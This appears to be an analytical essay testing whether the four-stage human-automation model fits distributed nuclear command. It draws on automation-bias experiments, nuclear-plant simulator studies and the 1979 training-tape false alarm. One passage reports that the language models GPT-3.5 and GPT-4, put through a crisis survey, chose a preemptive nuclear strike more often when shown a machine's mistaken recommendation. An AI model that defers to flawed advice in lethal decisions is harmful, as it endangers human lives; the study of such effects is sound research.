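# Limits of the Four-Stage Automation Model for Distributed Nuclear Command

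## The four-stage model and the nuclear decision it is asked to describe

The four-stage model is a framework for deciding how much of a task to automate. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published it in 2000 in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*. It divides a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and designers set the level of automation separately for each stage. The model comes from human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, and has become a standard reference for designers of cockpits, air traffic control rooms and military systems.

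Nuclear command concerns who may order the use of nuclear weapons, what information reaches that person, and how the order travels to the people who launch. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) explains that many countries have already automated parts of early warning, command and missile targeting, and that nuclear operations have relied for decades on systems that follow if-then rules written by people. Newer systems learn from data instead, and nuclear-armed states now have to decide which tasks, if any, to give them. The four-stage model may help with that choice, depending on how closely nuclear command resembles the work for which human factors researchers built the model, which is mostly the work of a person at a console.

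### Stages and levels

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens started from a simple model of human thought that was common in cognitive psychology, in which a person takes in signals through the senses, interprets them in working memory, decides on a response and carries it out. For example, a driver sees brake lights, judges that the gap is closing, decides to slow down and presses the pedal. The researchers then matched each step with a function that a machine could perform.

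Information acquisition is the sensing and recording of data. At a low level of automation, a motor might turn a radar dish where the operator points it. At a higher level, the machine sorts and highlights incoming data, and at a higher level still, it filters out some items before the operator sees them. Information analysis means drawing inferences from the data, for instance by projecting an aircraft's path or combining several readings into one value. Decision selection is the choice among courses of action. Action implementation is carrying out the chosen action, and automating it replaces the operator's hand or voice. The 2000 paper's example is a photocopier, which may or may not sort, collate and staple pages by itself.

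The four-stage model uses a ten-point scale to express how much of a stage the machine does. Sheridan and William Verplank drew up the original scale in 1978 for remotely operated undersea vehicles.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the human makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
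| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves |
| 6 | Allows the human a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if its own program calls for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, with no role for the human |

The wording suits decisions. The 2000 paper describes lower and higher levels for the other three stages in prose, without numbered definitions, so anyone who assigns a number to a stage such as information acquisition is reasoning by analogy.

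The main advance of the 2000 model was to rate each stage separately, whereas earlier users of the scale tended to give a whole system one number. These four levels form the system's automation profile, which shows differences between stages that a single number would average out, and so can distinguish systems that would otherwise get the same label. For example, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, rate Theater High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD), a US Army system that shoots down ballistic missiles, as relatively high on acquisition, analysis and decision selection, but low on action implementation because a person controls the firing.

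### How a designer chooses the levels

The 2000 paper also contains a design procedure. The designer lists the functions that a machine could take over, sorts them into stages and proposes a level of automation for each. The designer then checks the proposal against four primary criteria, all of which concern the human operator, and repeats the process until the design stops changing.

The first criterion is mental workload. Automation usually aims to reduce it, and a display that organizes incoming data often does, but a machine that needs a lot of setting up can add work at the busiest moment. The second is situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on and what will probably happen next. People tend to lose track of changes they did not make themselves. The third is complacency, the failure to monitor a machine that has nearly always worked. The last is loss of skill. Operators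 who stop practising a task do it badly when the machine fails and they have to take over.

Automation bias, which is closely related to complacency, is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its silence, instead of checking for oneself. It comes up constantly in writing on nuclear weapons. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who introduced the term in the 1990s, distinguished errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person misses something because no alarm sounded. The usual nuclear example is a case where the bias did not take hold. In 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the Soviet officer on duty at an early warning centre outside Moscow when the system reported incoming missiles. He had to decide whether to confirm the signal to a superior, and he judged it a malfunction. The political scientist Miller (2021), who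 retells the story, worries that a better machine might have produced a worse result, since Petrov might not have hesitated over a warning from a system with a record of high reliability.

A design that survives the primary criteria then faces secondary ones. The two that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens discuss at most length are the reliability of the automation and the cost of a wrong decision or action. They define risk as the product of an error's probability and its cost:

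risk = probability of error × cost of error

A mistaken order to use nuclear weapons would do so much harm that even a very small probability of error makes the expected harm large, whereas a program that recommends films can be wrong every day and do little harm. The probability of a mistaken order is also hard to estimate, because no early warning system has ever observed a real nuclear missile attack. Builders can test these systems only against simulations, exercises and false alarms.

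The model's standard advice for high-risk work follows from these criteria. Designers can automate information gathering and analysis heavily if the machinery is reliable. They should automate decision selection only moderately and leave the final choice to a person. Moderate here means roughly levels 3 to 5 on the ten-point scale, because from level 6 upward the machine acts unless somebody stops it.

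Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo applied this advice to military command in the US Army's Future Combat Systems. In this planned force, soldiers would supervise several robotic air and ground vehicles at once, sometimes while moving and under fire. They recommended very high automation of acquisition and analysis where needed, and moderate automation of decisions "unless 100 percent reliability can be assured", which they considered rare. They also held that a human would always oversee lethal systems and be able to override them, partly to avoid killing friendly troops and partly because commanders change their goals. Level 10 would therefore seldom be possible outside simple control functions.

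Their reasoning depends on what the operator still has to do. A display that reports status and combines sources leaves the raw data visible, and the operator has to work out which course of action is best. A machine that ranks the courses of action, or names the best one, has already made that judgment. The operator may then stop looking for alternatives that the machine did not list, and will be poorly prepared when the advice is wrong. The authors support the argument with experiments on simulated battlefield decisions. They also suggest that the levels need not stay fixed, and that a system could take on more work when its operator is overloaded and hand it back afterwards.

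THAAD does not fit this advice neatly, because it is a lethal system in service and its decision selection is highly automated. A person exercises control only at the last stage, by permitting the interceptor to fire. The same four-stage vocabulary can therefore describe two different safeguards, one in which a person chooses among options and one in which a person only approves the option a machine has chosen.

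### Nuclear command and the people in it

The United States publishes more about its nuclear command arrangements than other nuclear powers do, and most of the common terms come from its doctrine. The US Department of Defense, in *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, defines nuclear command and control (NC2) as the president's exercise of authority and direction over nuclear weapon operations through established command lines. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the personnel, procedures, facilities, equipment and communications through which the president exercises that authority. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired lieutenant general who once ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, calls NC2 "the ways" and NC3 "the means". Shanahan adds that people constantly confuse the two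 and that NC3 is larger than its diagrams suggest. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems.

US doctrine sets out five functions. Force management means assigning, training, deploying, maintaining and supplying nuclear forces. Planning means writing and revising the plans for using them. Situation monitoring means collecting, assessing and circulating information about forces, possible targets and world events. Decision-making covers the assessment, review and consultation that precede a decision on use. Force direction puts decisions into effect, including decisions to stop an operation or disable a weapon. Shanahan lists the five as functions of NC2, while the Department of Defense lists them as functions of NC3. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, in *CJCSI 5119.01C* (2007), the charter for managing the NC3 system, also count the equipment used for all five as part of that system.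 The disagreement matters little in practice because the five functions are the same in each version.

Situation monitoring starts with a worldwide network of US infrared satellites and radars that feeds the Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment System. The Department of Defense divides the system's work into surveillance, correlation, warning and assessment. Surveillance detects and reports events, and correlation combines those reports with one another and with intelligence. In the warning step, staff read automated displays and confirm by voice with the sensor sites that the data are valid. Assessment is a judgment of how likely it is that an attack is in progress. The commander of the North American Aerospace Defense Command, a joint US and Canadian headquarters, makes that judgment for North America. The commander of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for US nuclear forces,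 assesses potential attacks on American and allied space assets and validates missile warnings for areas outside North America. To raise confidence, the system looks for the same event in data from two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as a radar and an infrared satellite.

The assessment goes by emergency conference call to the president, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Advisers may make recommendations, but only the president can authorize the use of nuclear weapons. Most of the strike options will already exist. According to Harvey, a former Pentagon official, Strategic Command prepares them in advance and can also adapt plans quickly when something unforeseen happens. The president's decision then goes out to the forces as an emergency action message, an authenticated order in a set format.

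That message usually passes through the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. A second command centre is at Strategic Command's headquarters in Nebraska, and if an attack destroys both, aircraft take over. One of them, the E-6B, can relay orders to submarines, bombers and missile control centres, and can launch land-based Minuteman III missiles. Crews at the end of the chain check that an order is authentic and carry it out.

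Other nuclear powers differ in detail, but Lin observes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that in every known arrangement, a national leader or a small group of leaders makes the decision and a human chain of command passes it down. The chain must get an authorized order to the launchers and prevent a launch without one.

### A launch on warning, stage by stage

Launch on warning means ordering retaliation after an attack is detected but before it lands, so that missiles can be fired before the enemy destroys them on the ground. An intercontinental missile reaches its target in about half an hour, and detection, assessment and consultation take up a good part of that. Shanahan writes that the time to decide may shrink to minutes in such a case, whereas leaders may have days or weeks in other crises. In *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), the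 Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) classes launch on warning as a destabilizing posture and warns that a state that fears falling behind in AI may be more inclined to adopt it.

Suppose a state with this posture detects what appears to be a missile attack. Its satellites pick up the heat of rocket engines, and its radars later track the objects in flight. The equipment detects, filters and reports without waiting for permission, and the warning centre always receives the report. This stage is information acquisition, and level 7 is a reasonable estimate of its automation.

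At the warning centre, software merges the tracks into one picture of how many missiles are coming and where they will land. Officers call the sensor sites to confirm that the equipment is working. The commander then judges whether the attack is real. This stage is information analysis. Level 5 fits fairly well because the machine supplies a single interpretation of events, which goes up the chain of command if the commander approves it. An analyst who gave more weight to the commander's own judgment might choose level 4.

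Next the advisers present options to the head of state. Planners wrote these options long before, and planning software now sets aside those that do not suit the attack, leaving a handful. This is decision selection at level 3. If the software only listed every stored option with its expected effects, that would be level 2 of decision selection on the ten-point scale, but Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo count an unranked list with supporting data as help with information. Under either view, shortening the list counts as help with the decision.

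The head of state picks one of the options or refuses them all, and no machine takes part in that choice. The choice still has no separate level of automation, because it belongs to the same stage as the advisers' work, and level 3 means that a computer has narrowed the options and a person chooses from those that remain.

Finally, communications equipment carries the order to the launch crews, who authenticate it and turn their keys. Action implementation gets a 2 here, meaning that people do the work mostly by hand, with some help from machines, up to the moment of launch. The scale's wording does not really suit this task.

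| Step | Post | Stage | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors report an attack | Sensor sites | Information acquisition | 7 |
| The warning centre assesses it | Commander and staff | Information analysis | 5 |
| Advisers present options | Senior advisers and planners | Decision selection | 3 |
| The head of state decides | Head of state | Decision selection | 3 |
| Crews execute the order | Launch crews | Action implementation | 2 |

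The automation profile is therefore 7-5-3-2. These are illustrative estimates for an imaginary state, and any of them could reasonably be a step or two higher or lower. Real figures would be hard to get because, as Lin notes, the public does not know how any particular country uses AI for any particular NC2 purpose. The overall pattern matters more than the exact values: automation is highest where information comes in and decreases toward the launch, which is close to what the 2000 model recommends for dangerous work. The profile would also change as new tools were adopted. The Department of Defense names better decision support technology among its aims for modernizing NC3, and a planning tool that gave the president a single option would raise the third number from 3 to 4.

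### The appeal of the mapping

Part of the four-stage model's appeal is that military organizations already describe their work in similar terms, so an analyst can fit their plans into it easily. The Pentagon's strategy for linking its forces across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace, known as Joint All-Domain Command and Control, rests on three pillars, "sense", "make sense" and "act". *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes AI as central to the second pillar, where it is meant to absorb and analyse information faster so that commanders can decide sooner. Integrating NC3 is one of the strategy's five lines of effort. This qualifies Shanahan's statement in September 2025 that there was no evidence of any nuclear state intending to put AI directly into NC3 or into formal NC2 decision procedures. Shanahan expected AI to arrive indirectly,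 through neighbouring conventional systems, and a joint network of this kind is an obvious route.

The five doctrinal functions also partly fit the model. Situation monitoring covers acquisition and analysis, decision-making corresponds to decision selection, and force direction corresponds to action implementation. Some of Lin's examples of possibly useful AI fit these stages too. Merging data from air defence sensors belongs with monitoring, and offering commanders courses of action belongs with decision selection. Two other examples fit less well. Predicting when missile parts will fail is force management, and working out the best route for a cruise missile before a war is planning. Both happen well before any warning arrives, and the profile of the launch-on-warning case has no column for them.

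The advice that comes with the model is also attractive, because people who agree on little else in nuclear policy offer much the same. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, writing for the conservative Heritage Foundation, wants the Pentagon to use large language models to understand how conflicts escalate, but warns against reducing the human role in launch decisions. Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, writing for an arms control group, sees potential for AI in early warning and detection and draws a similar line. This agreement does not make the advice correct, but it helps explain why a framework that formalizes the line would find a ready audience.

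The four-stage model is also more precise than the usual government promise to keep a "human in the loop". That phrase would cover both a president who studies raw sensor data and one who approves a machine's only suggestion, while a profile distinguishes between them. *When the world's at stake*, an article in War on the Rocks, also finds the human-in-the-loop rule too simple, but proposes that regulators estimate the probability of an accidental launch for a given mix of AI and other components, and keep that probability below a set threshold. Horowitz and colleagues come closer to the four-stage model when they argue that the effect of automation depends partly on where in the nuclear enterprise it is used. They give equal weight to how designers build it and to the training and culture of its operators, which a profile of four numbers leaves out.

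Few people seem to have applied the model to nuclear decisions by name. Searches of the open literature turn up many works on automation bias in nuclear command, but none that uses the 2000 model to write out a profile for a decision to use nuclear weapons. Such a study may exist, in classified form or otherwise. The nearest published match to the model's advice is an essay by Miller, who argues that systems that recommend a course of action on nuclear use probably carry the highest risk of misuse, because users grow careless after seeing them perform well in peacetime and in wargames. In *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Hruby and Miller judge AI in nuclear systems by the specific application and the geopolitical setting. The closest case in which authors have used the model itself is THAAD, a defensive weapon that destroys incoming missiles.

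The mapping is thus mostly informal, and it rests on assumptions that its users rarely write down. To arrive at 7-5-3-2, an analyst treats the people in the table as one operator who shares the work with a machine to varying degrees. The analyst also assumes that the steps run in a fixed order from sensing to launch, although Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens called their sequence a simplification. In this order, the head of state decides only after receiving the assessment. Finally, the analyst assumes that the stages are separable, so that a government could raise the analysis level from 5 to 8 without changing the decision selection level of 3.

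## How well the model predicts what one operator will do

Researchers built the four-stage model for one person working with one machine, and they have run most of their experiments on that case. The assumptions behind a profile such as 7-5-3-2 should therefore cause the least trouble there. If the model predicts a single operator's behaviour poorly, there is little reason to trust it for a whole chain of command.

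### The lumberjack effect

The 2000 paper mostly gives advice, but later researchers turned the advice into a testable prediction. More automation should improve performance while the machine works and worsen it when the machine fails. Human factors researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues illustrate it with a navigation aid for surgeons in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for "degree of automation"). A more automated aid should make surgeons faster and more accurate while it works, but leave them in more trouble if it fails during an operation. The proposed cause of the added trouble is a loss of situation awareness.

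Testing the prediction requires a way to rank systems by how automated they are. A system has a higher degree of automation if it works at a higher level within a stage, if it takes on a later stage, or both. This definition can rank only some pairs of systems. In the imaginary launch-on-warning case, going from 7-5-3-2 to 7-5-4-2 clearly adds automation. But 7-5-4-2 and 7-6-3-2 can't be ranked against each other, because nobody knows how many levels of analysis equal one level of decision selection.

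Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues published the main evidence for the effect in 2014, in a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions within each experiment, calculated a rank correlation, and averaged the correlations across experiments. The correlation runs from −1 to +1, where +1 means that the measure rose consistently with the degree of automation.

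| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as rated by operators | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

All four averages were in the predicted direction, although the workload result narrowly missed statistical significance and results varied between experiments. Situation awareness, for example, improved with more automation in two of the 11 experiments that measured it.

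The most important finding for the four-stage model came from six experiments that compared a machine that helped with analysis and one that also helped to choose an action. More automation was correlated with better routine performance (+0.68) but worse performance after a failure (−0.90). The harm from automation therefore seemed to grow sharply once the machine helped to choose actions as well. The team suggested that people who choose actions themselves keep a better grasp of the situation. This is the best experimental support for the standard advice to automate analysis heavily and decisions only moderately.

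The evidence is also thin, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, and the same three researchers ran both. A rank correlation of −0.90 means that people with more automation almost always did worse after a failure, but it doesn't show how much worse.

### Licensed crews in a reactor simulator

Most of the participants in the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* looks separately at the four that used other people. More automation helped airline pilots with routine work, but military personnel doing an unfamiliar drone task performed worse with it. A third experiment, with active-duty military personnel, showed no effect. The fourth, with air traffic controllers, was the only one to measure performance after a failure, and it showed no effect on any measure.

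Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then reported their own experiment in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. They studied licensed nuclear power plant crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a plant's control room. The crews carried out realistic procedures with a computerized system that guided them through tests of the plant's pressure relief system. The experiment had four conditions, one manual and three with increasing automation. Eight crews worked in each condition, and the same crews worked under more than one. During the scenario, a valve failed to close and the crews had to deal with it.

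Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of the lumberjack prediction. Neither workload nor the crews' handling of the failure changed measurably. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple laboratory tasks to complex work.

Wickens, Onnasch, Angelina Sebok and Dietrich Manzey replied that the experiment was not a proper test. Their most serious objection is that a valve in the plant failed, while the system that guided the crews kept working throughout. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the guidance system itself stops working or gives a wrong instruction. When the fault is in the plant, a good guidance system may well help people to manage it, and more of its help may be better.

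Wickens and colleagues also criticized the measurements. In the situation awareness test, crews identified which plant readings mattered, but an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. The experiment didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't be compared with performance when something went wrong. Eight crews per condition may have been too few to reveal a difference. Operators did report feeling more "out of the loop" as automation increased, as predicted, and Wickens and colleagues thought that Jamieson and Skraaning had given these ratings too little weight.

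The objection about the valve is persuasive. In 2018, Jamieson and Skraaning had listed early results from what appears to be the same experiment, and they classified the crews' task performance as routine work. As far as eight crews per condition can show, trained crews can handle a plant fault at least as well with heavily automated procedures as without them. The results did not establish how crews would respond to a faulty procedure system. The reply also adds no new data on professionals, and it acknowledges that the effect's relevance to complex workplaces is still an open question.

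A missile warning centre could face a real attack, in which the equipment works and the emergency is outside, or a false alarm like the one in 1983, in which the equipment is wrong. The simulator experiment resembles the real attack, so it offers little reassurance about false alarms.

### Whether levels help designers at all

The dispute over the simulator grew out of a wider argument about levels of automation, which began with a position paper by the human factors researcher David Kaber. The *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published several responses. Kaber accepted that experiments on levels had given inconsistent results and that models of human information processing might not describe operators in complex systems. He still wanted to keep levels, partly because they are convenient and researchers had nothing better to give designers. He proposed developing more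 detailed models.

Jamieson and Skraaning wanted researchers to consider dropping levels of automation. They doubted that more detail would help, because the idea's predictions were still unreliable after more than 65 years of research, and they thought the concepts themselves were probably faulty. They quoted a 1985 judgment by the researcher Price that the human performance data needed to allocate functions "do not now exist, and they probably never will".

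Their other evidence came from engineers and operators who had tried to use levels. According to a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, several airlines wrote policies that arranged cockpit automation in a strict hierarchy. They later dropped it because pilots use the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in many combinations that do not fit a single ranking. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone was finding levels useful, and nobody said yes. The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, has also rejected levels for military systems. The main exception is the car industry, where the engineering body SAE classifies driving automation into six levels, though its classification leaves out automatic emergency braking.

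Some of this evidence counts more against a single scale than against the four-stage model, which lets an analyst rate each function separately. Jamieson and Skraaning anticipated this defence and answered that adding scales risks turning the theory into a description of one system at a time, with no general predictions. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) was more optimistic and argued that researchers could meet some of Kaber's concerns by simplifying parts of the trade-off model and elaborating others. Sheridan, one of the four-stage model's creators, thought that function allocation, the division of work between people and machines, might never become a science.

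If Sheridan is right, levels can still be useful as a vocabulary. Two officials who disagree about a planning tool can use them to check whether one means level 3 and the other level 4. But a profile used this way only describes what a system does and doesn't predict how well people will work with it.

Nuclear power regulators have continued to work with levels of automation despite the criticism. Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role*, reviewed methods of function allocation for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where they work. They screened 8,729 publications and kept 123, of which 112 discussed levels of automation. About 39% of the 123 used purely descriptive methods and 24% quantitative ones, and the quantitative share did not grow significantly over time. They also found that traditional methods did not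 suit new reactors, which divide safety functions among people, software and physical processes such as the natural circulation of cooling water.

Most of the publications recommended moderate automation, and nearly all of those that discussed keeping people in the loop said a person should make the decisions. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the descriptive methods are based on the same few frameworks. Dickerson and colleagues place moderate automation at levels 5 and 6. At level 6, a person has a limited time to veto an action before the system carries it out. That may be acceptable for a pump in a power plant, but for a launch order it would mean launching missiles unless someone objected in time.

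### Automation bias in military and nuclear experiments

Few experiments on automation use tasks that resemble nuclear command. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest in a national security setting, a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then received a recommendation from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The survey described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing, and the advice was sometimes wrong.

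People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Their willingness to follow the AI depended on how much they knew about the technology. The estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least background in AI, rose to 25% in the middle of the range, and fell to 16% for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence among people who know a little about a subject. But they counted every switch, including switches to a correct answer, so the curve measures reliance on AI more directly than error.

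Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. This time they analysed correct and incorrect advice separately, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer themselves. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, against 9.0% for the comparison group. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. Cadets also responded more to the adviser's record, and switched nearly twice as often when the survey described it as well tested.

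The result suggests that military training may reduce automation bias, but the groups differed in other ways. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, about what guessing would produce. People who cannot do a task have good reason to take advice, even if some of it is wrong. The gap in automation bias remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but they could not adjust for the three years between the surveys, during which AI chatbots became common. The experiment could also detect only errors of commission, not errors of omission.

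Both surveys concern a quick judgment by a junior operator, which is closer to a warning centre's work than a president's. Tao's *AI-nuclear integration*, a summary of an undergraduate thesis, comes closer to the launch decision. In the study, 113 people faced five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each one, they had less than two minutes to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. Some participants also saw a risk assessment that supposedly came from an AI system. After each of the first four crises, participants learned what had really happened.

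The fifth crisis was the false alarm. The indicators suggested low risk, but the machine put the chance of an attack at 67% and recommended a preemptive strike. Among participants whose machine had been reliable until then, 31.4% launched, compared with 8.8% of those with no machine and 9.1% of those who had seen the machine make an obvious mistake in an earlier crisis. Tao also gave the survey to the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They too launched more often with the machine's advice, but both models are now badly out of date.

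This is a student thesis with a small sample, so it deserves less weight than the larger surveys. The percentages correspond to 11 launches among 35 people with the reliable machine and three among 34 people without one, so a few different choices would have noticeably changed the result. Most participants had no relevant expertise, and survey participants don't face the consequences of a nuclear war. The study also had no group that received the same advice from a human expert, so participants may have been responding to confident advice of any kind.

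The experiment is also limited as a test of the four-stage model because the machine both assessed the threat and recommended the strike. It therefore cannot separate the effect of automated analysis from that of automated decision selection. A version with four groups could do so by giving one group no machine, one only the assessment, one only the recommendation, and one both.

### What carries over to nuclear command

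No government has a record of how leaders perform, with or without automation, when they decide whether to answer a nuclear attack. Exercises and simulators are more informative about warning crews than about heads of state. Crews do repeated work that can be simulated, so researchers could run an experiment like the one in the reactor simulator and make the warning software itself fail. A head of state might face the decision once, if ever, and simulations cannot reproduce what is at stake.

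The idea of practising with a faulty machine carries over fairly easily. In Tao's experiment, people who had seen the machine make one mistake launched about as often as people who had no machine. Dickerson and colleagues note that the US Missile Defense Agency already trains its control room operators on an exact copy of the real system, because they may never use the real controls. Such exercises could include convincing false reports, although crews who see too many of them might start to doubt a true warning. In the West Point results, cadets who were better at resisting bad advice were no better at accepting good advice.

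The case for leaving decision selection to people also carries over, as a precaution. The evidence for it is modest, but a mistaken launch would do so much damage that even modest evidence of harm is a good reason to keep a machine from recommending one. However, this evidence can't be used to estimate how much harm a given level of automation would do in nuclear command. Participants at a workshop described by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2025) knew of no process or metrics for assessing proposals to expand the use of AI in NC3. The four-stage model doesn't provide any either. Its formula for risk requires a probability of error, and no experiment so far makes it possible to derive that probability from a level of automation. If the imaginary state raised decision selection from level 3 to level 4, its officials would have some reason to expect more risk, but they couldn't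 calculate how much.

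## One operator or an organization spread over many sites

A decision to use nuclear weapons involves people in several places, most of whom never look at the same screen. The profile 7-5-3-2 does not show this because it represents them all as one operator.

Two premises, if true, seem to imply that no single automation profile can describe nuclear command. The first is that a profile describes the help a machine gives one person, since both the stages and the primary criteria concern an individual operator. The second is that in nuclear command, several posts share the judgment and each holds different information.

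A defender of the model could accept both premises and still reject the conclusion. People find a single average speed for a convoy useful even though every truck has its own driver. The argument therefore needs a third premise, that two organizations with the same profile can differ greatly in how likely they are to mistake a false alarm for an attack. Whether this is true depends on how organizations reach judgments.

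### How a ship's crew finds its position

*Cognition in the Wild* (1995), by the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, is the best-known account of an organization that reasons as a unit. It describes how navigation teams worked on US Navy ships, and Hutchins called what they did distributed cognition. Near land, a team had to work out the ship's position every few minutes. Two sailors stood outside, one on each side of the ship, sighted landmarks through a telescopic device, and reported the bearings by telephone to a third sailor, who wrote them in a log. A fourth drew each bearing as a line on a chart, and the ship was where the lines crossed. This sailor usually could not see the landmarks, and the two outside could not see the chart.

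Hutchins treated this work as one computation that included the chart, the log and the telephone line. The team could do things that no member could do alone. For example, three lines should meet at a point, and if they form a large triangle, the team knows that something is wrong. The team can make that check only on the chart, where it combines the separate observations. When a ship's gyrocompass failed as it entered harbour, the team had to calculate corrections by hand, and its members gradually changed who did which part of the calculation. Hutchins found that nobody planned the new arrangement, and that the team was using it before any member fully understood it.

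The level of automation describes little of how a ship's navigation team works. If somebody cut the team's telephone line, every instrument would still do as much as before, but the team could no longer fix the ship's position in the usual way. In Hutchins's computer simulations of groups, each member interpreted the same evidence from a slightly different starting point. Members who influenced one another strongly from the beginning quickly settled on one interpretation and kept it even when the evidence pointed elsewhere. Members who first worked alone considered more possibilities. More communication can therefore make a group's judgment worse, depending on when it happens.

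Human factors researchers have reached similar views about modern workplaces. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, argues that in aviation and nuclear power, one operator and one automated tool are difficult to separate from everything around them. She proposes that researchers predict how the whole system will respond to a failure. In one simulated space mission, her group recorded who was talking to whom by radio, information that a four-stage profile does not contain. They looked for sudden changes in the pattern after an emergency, such as an asteroid strike on the moon.

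### The training-tape alarm of 9 November 1979

Cold War false alarms show how this kind of reasoning works in a nuclear command system. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes the American network at the time. Its four main command posts were the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado; Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and that center's alternate in Maryland. Infrared satellites and the Pave Paws radars, which watched for submarine-launched missiles, sent their data directly to all four. Every other sensor reported only to NORAD, which analysed the data and passed on the results.

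Officers at these posts discussed doubtful signals in telephone conferences. A missile display conference dealt with ambiguous data, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior officers, and a missile attack conference would have brought in the president. From January 1979 through June 1980, they held 3,703 routine display conferences and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Only four events led to a threat assessment conference, and none led to a missile attack conference.

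One of the four came on 9 November 1979, when a test scenario of a mass Soviet attack got into NORAD's live warning system. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape, and it is still called the training tape incident. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, the scenario was actually part of a software test, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the way it had reached the live display. Secretary of Defense Harold Brown reconstructed the events in a memo to President Carter, which the White House aide Odom (1979) passed on in *NORAD False Alarm*.

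At NORAD, the display showed a mass raid that included more than 200 missiles from submarines. The staff could not tell at once that the attack was false, so they started to alert other posts and verify the data. After about a minute they began to notice contradictions. The satellites and radars were working normally, and none had reported a launch.

SAC and the Pentagon received the same false picture from NORAD, but they had their own lines from the sensors. Within 60 seconds of the first alert, officers at both posts had noticed anomalies that a real mass attack would not have produced. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, and its members agreed in less than six minutes that the warning was false. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts NORAD's assessment at eight minutes.

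Other people acted before the conference ended. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president or the secretary of defense on board. In the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979), officials told NATO allies that the fighters had been responding to an earlier alert. The political scientist Scott Sagan later found that there had been no such alert.

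Accounts differ on whether the crews who would have launched the weapons went on alert. Brown wrote that nobody ordered a higher alert for any nuclear forces. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes missile crews under the Great Plains who received the warning and strapped themselves into their chairs. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* also reports that missile and bomber crews were on alert. Both versions could be true if the crews saw the warning but never received an order to raise their readiness.

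The White House received warnings only by telephone. According to the memoirs of Robert Gates, who later directed the CIA, Odom woke the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. Gates may have mixed up two alarms, because the hour and the repeated 2s better fit a false alarm on 3 June 1980, when a faulty chip put 2s into messages about the number of missiles. In either case, Brzezinski could not check the report himself and had to wait for someone at another post to do it.

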